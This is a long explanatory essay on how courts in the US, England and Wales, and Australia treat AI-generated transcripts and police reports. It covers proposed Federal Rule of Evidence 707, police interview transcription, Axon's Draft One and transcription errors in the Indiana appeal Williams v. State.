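Under the present rules, an expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by offering the AI output through an employee who ran the program but knows nothing about how it works. The advisory committee drafted a new Rule 707 to prevent this.

The version published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert but that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes it. Such evidence would have to meet the same requirements as expert testimony. The version exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

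The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved" when a senior committee agreed to publish the draft, Bloomberg Law reported in *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Two public hearings followed. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May puts the total at more than 70, presumably including late comments.

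The Department of Justice was among the opponents, predicting in a letter that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. At the committee's May meeting, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. She also worried that a broad rule could make prosecutors defend routine technologies that combine AI with older methods, even though nobody seriously doubts them.

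Other opponents thought the rule would admit too much. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), shared the committee's aims but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to use AI evidence without an expert could imply that no expert is needed.

Supporters replied that parties are already offering such evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were seeing it in their cases. Software that only copies the contents of a phone may need no expert, she said, but software that analyses the copy to find patterns or infer relationships does work that an expert would normally do. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that under current law a judge could admit that kind of analysis through an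 ordinary witness without testing its reliability.

The committee preferred a longer redraft, which refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to show that the system was reliable. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The rule would not cover facts that courts already accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.

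This addresses the concern that the rule would encourage parties to offer evidence without experts, but it makes the rule more expensive to comply with. It does little to address the objection of the Department of Justice, which told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft yet and to consult technologists and trial lawyers in the autumn. The consultation was to cover whether the country needs the rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by the group LCJ. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was still more than three years from taking effect.

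The committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360 reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rulemaking project amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

### Whether Rule 707 would cover transcripts

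Speech recognition fits the redraft's definition of artificial intelligence, which includes systems that make predictions, because a recogniser predicts the next word. The condition that Rule 702 would apply if a person gave the same evidence is harder to meet.

The test under Rule 707 is whether a human witness would need expertise to do the same task. Transcribing clear speech usually doesn't require any. A juror can listen to Ms Ortiz and understand her, and a colleague can repeat her words without training in phonetics. A machine transcript of a clear recording therefore seems to fall outside the rule, however complicated the software is.

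Forensic transcribers, however, use specialised methods to decipher a faint voice in a noisy street, and a court may treat their conclusions as expert opinion. Courts also sometimes let police officers interpret recordings as ordinary witnesses because the officers know the speakers' voices or slang, so poor audio would not always trigger the rule. Translation is more likely to trigger it, since US courts treat interpreters as experts. The rule would probably apply if software turned Spanish speech directly into English text.

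The party offering the transcript can avoid Rule 707 by arguing that the speech is clear, but then the jury can listen to the recording instead. If the speech is unclear, the argument for requiring an expert is much stronger. If the audio is gone, nobody can establish whether the speech was clear. A sensible court would make that party show that the recording was clear, though the redraft does not expressly require this.

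Speaker labels are also uncertain. Recognising a colleague's voice is an everyday skill, but diarization software compares voices mathematically, and a human witness who used that method would need to be an expert. The company could reply that the method does not matter, because anyone who knew the people at the meeting could have labelled the lines by ear.

AI-generated notes also differ in how much they infer from what was said. A summary stating that Ms Ortiz apologised for a delay reports what any listener could have heard. A clinical note that includes a diagnosis inferred from a patient's description goes further, because normally only a medical expert could testify to the diagnosis. Police reports drafted from body-camera audio by software such as Axon's Draft One fall somewhere between the two. The officer who signs such a report may become the witness for it, as with a handwritten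 report.

Owens's distinction between copying and analysis helps explain the disagreement. Speech recognition software infers the words, which is a good reason to test its reliability, but people tend to treat it like a photocopier because a transcript looks like a copy of speech. Requiring an expert for every transcript would still be wasteful, because when a recording exists, someone can play the disputed sentence in ten seconds.

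Even if the rule never takes effect, Ms Ortiz's lawyer can use the questions in the redraft's committee note. One is whether the training data represent the people in the case, which matters if Ms Ortiz has an accent that the software handles badly. Another is whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions. The judge should also consider what the system deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A company that has destroyed the audio cannot run the software on it again. Other questions concern independent testing and how much information the opponent has received. A judge can already consider these points under Rule 403, or when a lawyer challenges a Rule 902(13) certificate.

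The committee has a separate working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which might conceivably help her more. It would apply when a party claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part". She would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The company would then have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual.

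The draft defines generative AI broadly enough to include systems that create text. If the software invented an entire sentence, Ms Ortiz could argue that generative AI had fabricated part of the transcript. But the drafters were concerned with fakes that a party presents as genuine, and the company could reply that its software did produce this transcript. Her argument would be even weaker if the software had misheard "didn't". A judge might well treat both errors as ordinary mistakes and leave them to the jury. Brinsa reports that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of warning signs for the note. One is that a party offers a derivative without the native file, which would include a transcript offered without its recording.

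### England and Wales

English courts rely less on technical rules of admissibility and more on the judge's assessment of how much weight evidence deserves. In civil cases, hearsay is generally admissible. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, the court considers, among other things, whether the original speaker could reasonably have come to court and whether the statement was an edited account. English law has no equivalent of the strict US requirement for the original recording. In *Masquerade Music v Springsteen* (2001), the Court of Appeal effectively held that the old "best evidence" rule no longer applies, although a party that withholds available audio can expect the judge to ask why.

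In England, under Rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party that receives a transcript through disclosure is treated as accepting its authenticity unless it serves notice requiring the other side to prove it at trial. The deadline is the last date for serving witness statements or seven days after disclosure, whichever is later. Someone in Ms Ortiz's position should serve the notice, ask for the audio and give her own account of the disputed words in her witness statement.

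Criminal courts are stricter. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of machine output depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering the output must prove that the information was accurate. This could apply if an officer told the software that "Speaker 2" was the suspect, though it is less clear that ordinary speech counts as supplied information. A judge can also exclude prosecution evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. The defence would ask for this if a transcript was the only record of an alleged confession.

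English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the 1984 Act once required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement burdensome and ineffective, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The courts then returned to an older presumption they had developed for mechanical devices.

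In the Post Office scandal, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices after the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches. The system had faults, but the Post Office controlled most of the information defendants needed to prove them. A person disputing a machine transcript can face a similar problem, because the vendor holds the test results and system logs.

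In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a review of how courts should treat evidence that software generates, and it took submissions until 15 April. It suggested leaving out material that a device simply captures, such as text messages and photographs. A machine transcript is hard to classify under that division because a device captures the audio but software generates the text.

The presumption should not help much with transcripts even in its present form. A recogniser that writes "yeah" during a pause may be working as designed. A court can accept that the program was working properly and still have no good reason to believe that the defendant spoke. Defence lawyers should make this point early, before the argument becomes about whether the software has a bug. They can support it with published tests of the same software on similar recordings, and should ask the prosecution for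 the audio and any accuracy tests.

Restoring section 69 would not solve the problem either. Someone could truthfully certify that the servers were running normally even if the transcript was full of hallucinations. The prosecution would need to show that the software was accurate enough for the purpose on audio like that in the case. For a single disputed sentence, the recording would be more useful than even that evidence.

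### Australia

In *Butera v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1987), Australia's High Court took a view much like the American one, that the recording is the evidence of the conversation and a transcript helps the jury understand it. Australian courts have accepted transcripts from police officers who became "ad hoc experts" by repeatedly listening to an unclear recording. Fraser has criticised this practice because repeated listening can strengthen a mistaken belief about the words.

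Australian legislation now allows more direct use of transcripts. Section 48 of the federal Evidence Act 1995, which several states have closely followed, lets a party prove the words on a recording by tendering a document that "is or purports to be" a transcript of them. The Act also abolished the old requirement to produce original documents. A machine transcript could therefore be admitted more easily than in a US federal court, even if the recording still exists.

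Under section 146 of the Act, if a court could reasonably find that a device ordinarily produces a certain result when used properly, the court presumes that it did so on the occasion in question. In the Act's example, a party need not prove that a photocopier was making complete copies. Whether a speech recogniser ordinarily produces an accurate transcript depends on the recording. It might do so for a lawyer dictating in a quiet office but not for a group arguing in a car park.

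An opponent can defeat the presumption with evidence that raises a doubt about it, without having to prove the transcript wrong. A conflicting transcript from a second recogniser might be enough. The Act also lets a party request the underlying recording or ask the other side to call a witness who was involved in producing the document. If the other side refuses without reasonable cause, the judge may exclude the transcript. Judges can also exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence or warn the jury that evidence may be unreliable.

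In New South Wales, a Supreme Court practice note in force since February 2025 separately prohibits lawyers from using generative AI to write the content of affidavits and witness statements, because these should contain a person's own knowledge. The note's definition of generative AI excludes tools that only transcribe and do not generate substantive content, so a lawyer may use software to transcribe an interview with a witness. The ban probably applies if the same software tidies the answers into a statement. Software that adds a sentence nobody said has arguably generated content too.

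## Police interviews and reports drafted from audio

Police in England and Wales record their interviews with suspects, but a jury usually learns what the suspect said from a typed transcript. Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, told a House of Lords Public Services Committee inquiry that the codes of practice on recording don't require the police to produce a transcript (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 3 September 2025). Lord Blencathra, one of the peers who questioned her, had introduced the regulations on twin-deck tape recording as a Home Office minister in the 1990s. He said everyone had assumed that courts would play the tapes.

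According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the inquiry covered transcripts of interviews with suspects, witnesses and victims, and other recordings used as evidence. The committee published uncorrected transcripts of its hearings, so neither the peers nor the witnesses had yet had a chance to fix mistakes in how their words were recorded.

### From the interview room to the jury

Suppose detectives interview a man named Dunne about a burglary. He says, "I was at my sister's till ten," while his solicitor talks over him. The recording picks up both voices.

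The first written account of a police interview is often a short summary for the Crown Prosecution Service, whose lawyers use it when deciding whether to charge the suspect. The police normally produce the full record later, on a form called the MG15, if the case is going to the Crown Court. Three officers described this process in the Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) of 17 September. Civilian typists do most of the transcription, and one typist can take a day to transcribe half an hour of audio. Detective Sergeant Ben Stephenson of the Metropolitan Police said that months or even years could pass between the interview and the request for the record.

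There are no national standards for these records. Some forces type every word, while others let the typist summarise parts of the interview, so someone with no legal training decides what matters. Haworth met a group of typists who never used question marks, because an officer had once told one of them not to. Other typists in the same force were horrified. Some typists put a question mark after everything an officer says, which can make an accusation look like an enquiry. In *U.S. v. Smith*, the difference between a question and a statement helped decide whether a suspect had asked for a lawyer.

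The officer in charge of the case then checks the transcript and signs a statement that it is accurate. In cases of everyday crime, this officer often did not conduct the interview. Stephenson said that such an officer reads the transcript "as blind as anyone else in this room". The officer can still play the recording, but Stephenson also described heavy caseloads and little time.

Both sides receive the transcript and can listen to the recording. Their barristers agree on the parts the jury should hear, and a prosecutor and a police officer usually read these aloud, one of them taking the suspect's part. Stephenson found it bizarre that the prosecution performs the defendant's interview. Barristers who gave evidence the same day were less worried. In the Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), Harpreet Sandhu KC of the Bar Council rejected the suggestion of "amateur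 dramatics" and said that lawyers read the extracts responsibly.

Even a responsible reading leaves out the suspect's voice. Haworth's colleagues James Tompkinson and Felicity Deamer gave about 250 participants either the audio of an interview or a transcript of it. The two groups differed significantly on whether they thought the interviewee was telling the truth. Tompkinson said the size and direction of the effect would depend on the interviewee, so the transcript won't always favour the same side.

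Words missing from a transcript can count against a defendant. Under section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a jury may sometimes hold it against a defendant that he relies on a fact he did not mention when the police questioned him. Dunne did mention his sister. But if a typist summarised that part of the interview, or software dropped the overlapping speech, he will seem not to have mentioned her, and his alibi may look like a later invention. Haworth raised the same concern about summaries. The transcript must also record the police questions accurately, even when the suspect answers "no comment" throughout, because the jury must know what he had the chance to explain.

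The witnesses disagreed about how often transcripts contain errors. Sandhu and two other lawyers looked for a Court of Appeal case about a miscarriage of justice caused by poor recording or transcription, and found none. Sam Skinner KC of the Criminal Bar Association could not point to a problem with the accuracy of suspects' transcripts in the previous 18 years. But Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall of the Metropolitan Police said he regularly found errors when going through transcripts at court, and had dealt with several in a trial the week before.

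They may both be right if barristers catch the errors before the jury hears them. Skinner said that he and Sandhu always check the recording, working through the night if they have to. Other barristers may not have time. Haworth recalled receiving a file as a barrister half an hour before a trial, when the interview recording was 45 minutes long and the walk to court took 15 minutes. The lack of appeals is also weak evidence, because unnoticed errors don't lead to appeals. Helen Fraser told the committee that her research group had tried several times to count such cases, but there is no database to sample.

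### Speech recognition in police interviews

Tompkinson knew of five police forces that had started using automatic transcription by September 2025. It appeals to forces because typing up half an hour of audio takes a day, and typists who leave are getting harder to replace. Greater Manchester Police had not recruited any for over a decade.

Kempshall's colleagues in the Metropolitan Police's specialist crime units had been informally testing AI transcription. The software was much faster than the typists but made more errors. It struggled when several people spoke, and added a third speaker to a two-person conversation. In an interview, that kind of error could attribute some of the suspect's answers to someone who does not exist. Greater Manchester Police also looked at AI transcription and decided against it because of the error rate. Superintendent Mark Kenny gave the region's varied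 accents as one reason.

Such transcripts need a lot of correction. At 150 words a minute, a half-hour interview contains about 4,500 words. Harrington and her colleagues found about 20 plausible but meaning-changing errors per 1,000 words in clear recordings, which would mean about 90 in an interview of that length. A suspect who mumbles or a solicitor who interrupts could add more. Errors that make no sense are easier to catch, as in Harrington's example of "Touch wood we'll be alright" becoming "Touch wood with we alright".

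Harrington thinks software could produce a first draft of a clear interview as part of a carefully managed process, but should never work unsupervised. This is feasible for specialist crime units, which have officers who can spend extra time on the errors, but probably not for a detective with dozens of burglaries to investigate.

A Metropolitan Police rule limits the risk. Outside the specialist trials, an officer may use an AI transcript to review an interview and prepare the summary for prosecutors, but not to create the MG15. A typist still produces the record for trial.

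This protects defendants in the Crown Court better than those in magistrates' courts, where most criminal cases in England and Wales end. Stephenson said that the police do not routinely produce a full transcript for a magistrates' trial. Fiona Rutherford, chief executive of JUSTICE, pointed out that a prosecutor there may have 15 cases to prepare and cannot give each one the same attention. If Dunne's summary leaves out his sister, it may be the only account of the interview that the prosecutor reads, and there will be no transcript to check it against. Dunne would have to tell his solicitor, who could then play the recording.

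The rule may also have less effect in the Crown Court than it seems to, because an officer who has read the AI transcript before charge may later check the typist's version with an idea already of what the suspect said. Harrington similarly warns that when evidence-storage systems offer a transcript at the click of a button, it could influence the investigating officers even if it never becomes evidence. Several forces told her team that they were also exploring speech recognition for body-camera footage and emergency calls, where the important words are often spoken far from the microphone or hard to hear.

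For Dunne, the most useful safeguard is the joint police and prosecution procedure, which emphasizes keeping the original audio. The recording contains the sentence that the transcript left out, but the safeguard works only if somebody listens to that part.

### What the witnesses wanted and what the government did

The linguists wanted courts to play the recording, give the jury a reliable transcript alongside it and stop reading transcripts aloud. Kempshall largely agreed. He had seen officers reduce a four-hour interview to ten minutes of clips, which would have been very difficult with cassettes. If courts routinely played recordings, the transcript would be only a reading aid.

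There are reasonable objections to playing interview recordings in court. Kenny thought that some suspects would come across far worse on video than on paper, because people in custody are in a difficult position. He preferred to let the court decide in each case. Sandhu said that playing a murder suspect's interviews in full could take three or four days, and that in some courtrooms any recording sounds as if everyone is sitting in a goldfish bowl. These are good reasons to play short clips and fix the loudspeakers, but weaker reasons to have the prosecution read out a disputed sentence when the court could listen to it.

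Whatever courts do, lawyers will still need transcripts to prepare their cases, because they can't skim a recording. Tompkinson therefore wanted all police forces to use the same layout, policy on summaries and checking process. He thought decent headphones for typists would be a better investment than AI. Rutherford was more hopeful about the technology and suggested that software could check human-typed transcripts for omissions. This seems a sensible use, because a typist could rule out a false alarm by listening for a few seconds.

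The Public Services Committee (2025) published its letter to the policing minister, Sarah Jones, on 2 December, and Jones (2026) replied for the government on 10 February. In a separate letter that month about AI in policing, Katz (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, described a £115 million programme to help forces use AI. He said the programme would ensure rigorous testing of tools before officers used them. Skinner had told the committee he was sceptical because nobody had produced evidence that AI could transcribe interviews properly. Publishing the results of those tests would partly address his concern.

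In *New inquiry* (2026), Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced on 25 November that it will examine how police forces use new technology and whether the technology delivers the promised benefits. The committee notes that forces already use AI for note taking and transcription.

### US reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some police departments in the United States use software that writes the officer's account of an incident. The best known is Draft One, which Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, released in April 2024.

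Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. At launch, it did not use the video, so a gesture appeared in the draft only if someone mentioned it aloud. The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer must add details. Before using the text, the officer must deal with these gaps and confirm having reviewed the draft. Departments can also turn on a setting that inserts obviously wrong sentences to catch officers who approve drafts without reading them.

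SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post that relies on reporting by the television station FOX 13, describes a draft police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told the station that the software had "picked up on the movie that was playing in the background", which was Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*. The blog post attributes the draft to Draft One, which the department was testing alongside a rival, Code Four. The story rests on Keel's account, but he works for the department and had no obvious reason to invent it.

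The software had transcribed real speech but did not identify it as coming from a television. The mention of a frog made the error too obvious for anyone to file the report, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the report might have attributed a line such as "I told you to get rid of the gun" to a real person.

SmarterArticles gives another example of an error that a tired officer could easily miss. A suspect reaches toward his waistband, but the report says he reached into it. Reaching toward a waistband is ambiguous, but reaching into it suggests he was going for a weapon, which could help justify a search or a shooting.

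### Time, detail and memory

The main argument for this software is that officers spend a large part of their shifts writing reports. Axon has advertised an 82% reduction in writing time at the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado. Keel told FOX 13 that AI was saving him six to eight hours a week.

In the best test of whether AI drafting saves police time, it had no significant effect on how long officers took to write reports. *No Man's Hand*, a 2024 paper by Ian Adams and colleagues in the Journal of Experimental Criminology, describes the randomised trial, which covered 755 reports by 85 patrol officers at a medium-sized US department. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports from a full year, had the same result. Officers may have typed less but spent the time they saved checking and correcting the drafts. If so, better models will save time only if officers check less or the drafts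 become good enough to need less checking. The trial tested an early version of the software in one department, so other departments might get different results. They should measure the time rather than rely on officers' impressions.

Supporters also say the software produces fuller reports. Axon reported a blind comparison in which drafts written with its software did as well as or better than officers' own reports on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. These criteria did not include accuracy, so a report could score well on terminology and coherence while attributing a sentence to the wrong witness.

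In 2024 the Associated Press described a report that the software had drafted for Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, after a search for suspects. The software took eight seconds, and Gilmore considered the report better than anything he could have written. It included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, a detail Gilmore did not remember hearing.

That detail might have helped the investigation. It also shows why critics worry about officers' memories. A police report is supposed to record what the officer saw and heard, and courts rely on it partly because the officer can later testify to it. If Gilmore signs a report that mentions the colour and rereads it before a trial, he may come to remember hearing it. The prosecution could then present his testimony and the recording as two independent sources, although his testimony about the colour came from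 the recording.

Wording can change what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the first group said they had seen broken glass, compared with 14% of the second, though the film showed none. Police officers differ from these students because they took part in the event and know that software wrote the draft. But the draft is far more detailed than a single verb, and officers read it while deciding what to put on record.

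The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, has suggested that officers record their memories before they see any AI text. A short dictated account would preserve the officer's version and give lawyers something to compare with the draft. It would also take up some of the time the software is meant to save, which may be why departments have been slow to ask for it.

### Who chose the words

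A defence lawyer who doubts a report can normally ask the officer why they wrote it that way. For example, the lawyer can ask why the officer wrote that a suspect reached "into" his waistband rather than "toward" it, and whether the officer saw the hand go in. An officer who used Draft One may only be able to answer that the word was already in the draft and looked right.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep its first draft, which would show which words the software had chosen. The draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. Axon's logs could show that someone had used the software, but not how the text had changed. An Axon product manager had said the company did this deliberately, to spare police and prosecutors more work on disclosure. That is a poor reason, because the defence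 often needs the material that prosecutors would have to disclose.

In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI for the time being. The office had seen an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who was not at the scene.

Utah and California passed laws on AI-drafted police reports in 2025. Under Utah's SB 180, a report written wholly or partly by generative AI must include a disclosure of that fact, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. The defence then knows to ask about the AI's role, but the disclosure does not give them the AI's draft.

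California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a police report written with AI to name each AI program used and state that AI wrote some or all of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. For as long as the department keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio the report was based on. The law also restricts what vendors may do with the data.

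A lawyer who has the first draft can compare it with the final report. If the officer changed the software's "toward" to "into", the lawyer can ask what the officer remembered that justified the change. The lawyer can also ask whether the officer noticed an "into" that the software wrote and the officer kept. But SB 524 also provides that the draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer would have trouble presenting it as an earlier, contradictory account by the officer. This seems fair, since the officer did not write the draft and may have rejected parts of it.

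SB 524's larger weakness is that it requires departments to identify the footage but does not say how long they must keep it. California's separate guidance on body cameras recommends keeping footage for at least two years if it shows an arrest, but only 60 days if it has no evidential value. Other rules will often require departments to keep it longer, particularly during a prosecution. If a department deletes the footage before someone disputes a quotation in the report, that person could still find out whether the software or the officer wrote the quotation, but would struggle to prove that they never said it.

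## Court transcripts and archives, where the text becomes the official record

Appeal judges rely on the trial transcript to find out what happened in the courtroom, because they were not there and do not hear the witnesses again. An error in a police report matters less, because the report is only one of several pieces of evidence and a defence lawyer can question the officer who signed it. If the transcript attributes an objection to the wrong person and nobody notices, the judges will probably decide the appeal as if that person had made it.

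### What a certificate adds

In US federal courts, a transcript becomes official when the court reporter, or another person the court has designated, certifies it. Section 753 of Title 28 of the United States Code makes a certified transcript "prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony and proceedings, so courts presume it is correct until a party shows otherwise. An uncertified transcript gets no such presumption, even if it is more accurate.

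The same section requires courts to record their sessions word for word, by shorthand, sound recording or another approved method. The original notes or recording go to the clerk of the court, who must keep them for at least ten years. The section does not bar a reporter from using software to write a first draft, but a named person has to vouch for the result.

The standard federal certificate is one sentence stating that the text is "a correct transcript from the record of proceedings". To sign it honestly, the certifier must compare the text with the notes or, if the transcript was made from a recording, with that recording. A stenographer has already heard the whole trial once, but someone who certifies a machine's draft may not have been there. That person needs at least six hours to listen to six hours of testimony, plus time to stop and make corrections.

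Certification also gives the court someone to hold responsible, whereas a court cannot hold a speech recogniser in contempt. The Indiana Lawyer's *IN Supreme Court finds court reporter in contempt for delays* describes a reporter who repeatedly filed a transcript late and disobeyed the court's orders.

The Texas Supreme Court's decision of 4 December 2026 concerned only depositions, so it does not settle who may certify the transcript of a Texas trial.

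### Correcting the record on appeal

Suppose a federal jury convicts a man named Novak. During the trial, a witness repeated a rumour about him and his lawyer objected, but the transcript attributes the objection to the prosecutor. Novak could lose his appeal because of this misattribution. If the defence objected at trial, the government usually has to show that the judge's mistake was harmless. If the defence did not object, Novak has to show that the mistake was obvious, that it probably affected the outcome and that it seriously damaged the fairness or reputation of the proceedings.

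Novak's appeal lawyer can have the label corrected under Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. If the prosecution agrees that the defence made the objection, the two sides can sign a statement saying so. If they disagree, the trial court decides, using the reporter's notes, any recording and the judge's memory. Appeal courts rarely overturn that decision unless it is plainly unreasonable or someone deliberately falsified the record.

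Either the trial court or the appeal court can correct a material mistake, even after the record has gone to the appeal court. The correction can be sent as a supplemental record, which leaves the original transcript in place. The rule only allows corrections that make the record match what happened at trial, so Novak cannot use it to add evidence that the jury never heard.

If there is no usable transcript, Rule 10(c) lets the person appealing write a statement of the evidence from the best available sources, including memory. The other side has 14 days to object, and the trial court settles the final version. This might work for a twenty-minute hearing but not for a three-week trial, and it is harder still for a lawyer who joined the case after the trial. In *United States v. Selva* (1977), a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because a substantial part of the transcript was missing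 and the defendant had a new lawyer. Some other federal appeals courts require the defendant to show how the gap harmed the appeal.

Indiana has a similar procedure. Under Rule 32 of its appellate rules, a party who disputes the transcript asks the trial court to resolve the disagreement. The trial court can make corrections until the last brief in the appeal is due, and after that the party needs the appellate court's permission.

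### The Indiana footnote

On 23 July 2026 the Court of Appeals of Indiana decided *Williams v. State*, the overdose case whose transcript attributed several speakers' words to other people. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) reproduces most of the footnote. 404 Media and Prevail name Judge Paul Felix as its author, while Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) names Jeffrey L. Marchal. The court usually sits in panels of three, so both judges may have taken part.

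The footnote lists three misattributed passages. The transcript attributes a motion, presumably the prosecution's, and the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court, and an objection, presumably the defendant's, to the bailiff. It also gets the names of witnesses and lawyers wrong and contains "numerous typos that change the meaning" of testimony, questions or objections.

The transcript in Williams attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial judge and an objection to the bailiff. Had the judge really delivered that argument, Williams would have had a strong ground for appeal, but the appeal judges could tell from the context that the attribution was wrong. They could also guess who had made the objection, because bailiffs do not object to evidence. Context would have helped much less if the software had swapped two prosecution witnesses who were describing the same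 evening.

The court found that the errors did not prevent it from reviewing the case, in which Williams had received a 40-year sentence. In a footnote, it reminded people who use AI to prepare transcripts that they must proofread the result. The ruling is a memorandum decision, which is not binding precedent in Indiana.

The court inferred from the kinds of errors it saw that the reporter had used generative AI, but it named no product. Language Log argues that the reporter almost certainly used speech-to-text software for a first draft and failed to correct it, which is not what most people mean by generative AI. That explanation seems more likely, because software that labels speakers commonly mistakes one for another. But the distinction has become less clear now that some speech recognisers use a large language model to write the words.

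The greater concern in Simple Justice is who will catch such errors. Trial lawyers are supposed to correct transcripts, but many don't bother and others cannot remember who said what. A new lawyer who takes over for the appeal has no memory of the trial, so their best protection is the recording, if the court made one.

Courts can prevent many of these errors by recording each speaker on a separate microphone and channel. The software can then label the judge's words by channel instead of comparing voices. Prevail does this for people who join remotely and has staff monitor the labels when several people share a room. Separate channels work less well when a lawyer walks over to the witness and both speak into the same microphone.

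### Hearings with no transcript at all

The strongest argument for using software is that many hearings have no transcript. In *Jameson v. Desta* (2018), a California prisoner had sued a doctor for malpractice and lost. He could not afford a private court reporter and the court did not provide one, so his appeal failed for lack of a transcript. The California Supreme Court ruled that courts must give people too poor to pay court fees a way to obtain a verbatim record.

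That did not solve the problem, because there were too few reporters and state law banned electronic recording in most civil cases. Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told* reports that two legal nonprofits told the California Supreme Court in June 2026 that the shortage had become a crisis. On 10 August the court ruled that judges must allow electronic recording when no certified reporter is available, according to CalMatters' *No court reporter?* (2026). KFI AM 640's *California Court Case May Change Court Transcript Future* (2026) had estimated that a ruling could affect more than a million hearings a year.

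In November, Los Angeles County made it easier for people in certain cases to request an official audio record if the court has no reporter and they cannot afford a private one (Dangelantonio, 2026, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*).

California's ruling is about recording and does not require courts to accept machine transcripts. But lawyers can't easily search or quote recordings until they are transcribed, and software is the cheapest way to do that. For a tenant who would otherwise have no record, a machine transcript with the audio attached is a large improvement, even if it contains errors. The argument for using one is weaker in a murder trial, where the court can find a reporter.

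National surveys are weaker evidence of a shortage of court reporters than they may seem. The Thomson Reuters Institute reports that 68% of judges and court professionals in a 2025 survey said their courts had been short of staff in the previous year, but that figure covers all staff. A later survey, described in *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment* from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises US state courts, found that the shortages were worst among clerks. In October 2026, the Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* reported that NCSC had identified both benefits and risks in AI transcription. The newspaper called AI transcription a promising tool for making transcripts more available.

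The speed of transcription can matter as much as its cost. Pachmayr (2025), in *Involuntary Commitments, Artificial Intelligence & Expedited Appeals*, warns that people temporarily committed to mental health treatment by Indiana courts can be left without meaningful relief on appeal. A temporary commitment lasts at most 90 days, and a court reporter ordinarily has 45 days to file a transcript, so the commitment can easily end before the appeal does.

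### The court reporters' case

Court reporters have an interest in keeping software out of their jobs, but some of their arguments are good. The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) stresses that a stenographer is an impartial officer of the court who must follow state laws and court rules. A stenographer in the room can also ask a mumbling witness to repeat an answer, while software run on the recording afterwards can only output a guess.

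ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* (2024) mentions cases in which appeal courts overturned convictions because recording and transcription equipment had failed. Kristin Anderson, a court reporter in Denton, Texas, told the magazine that witnesses are anxious and speak fast, and that an algorithm "may change the meaning" of what they say. During the 2023 murder trial of the South Carolina lawyer Alex Murdaugh, his lawyers ordered a rough transcript from a digital recording of an earlier day. ABA Journal reports that it was "not of much use", though the trial continued. The equipment failures and the Murdaugh draft are weak evidence about current speech recognition.

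KYCRA, the court reporters' association in Kentucky, makes a more durable argument about traceability. If an appeal court questions a transcript three years after the trial, it will need to know which software produced it, when, and who certified it. Courts can answer this objection by keeping better records. The association also values stenographic notes as a safeguard. But few lawyers can read them, while anyone can listen to a recording, and Kentucky's trial courts have long used video as the official record.

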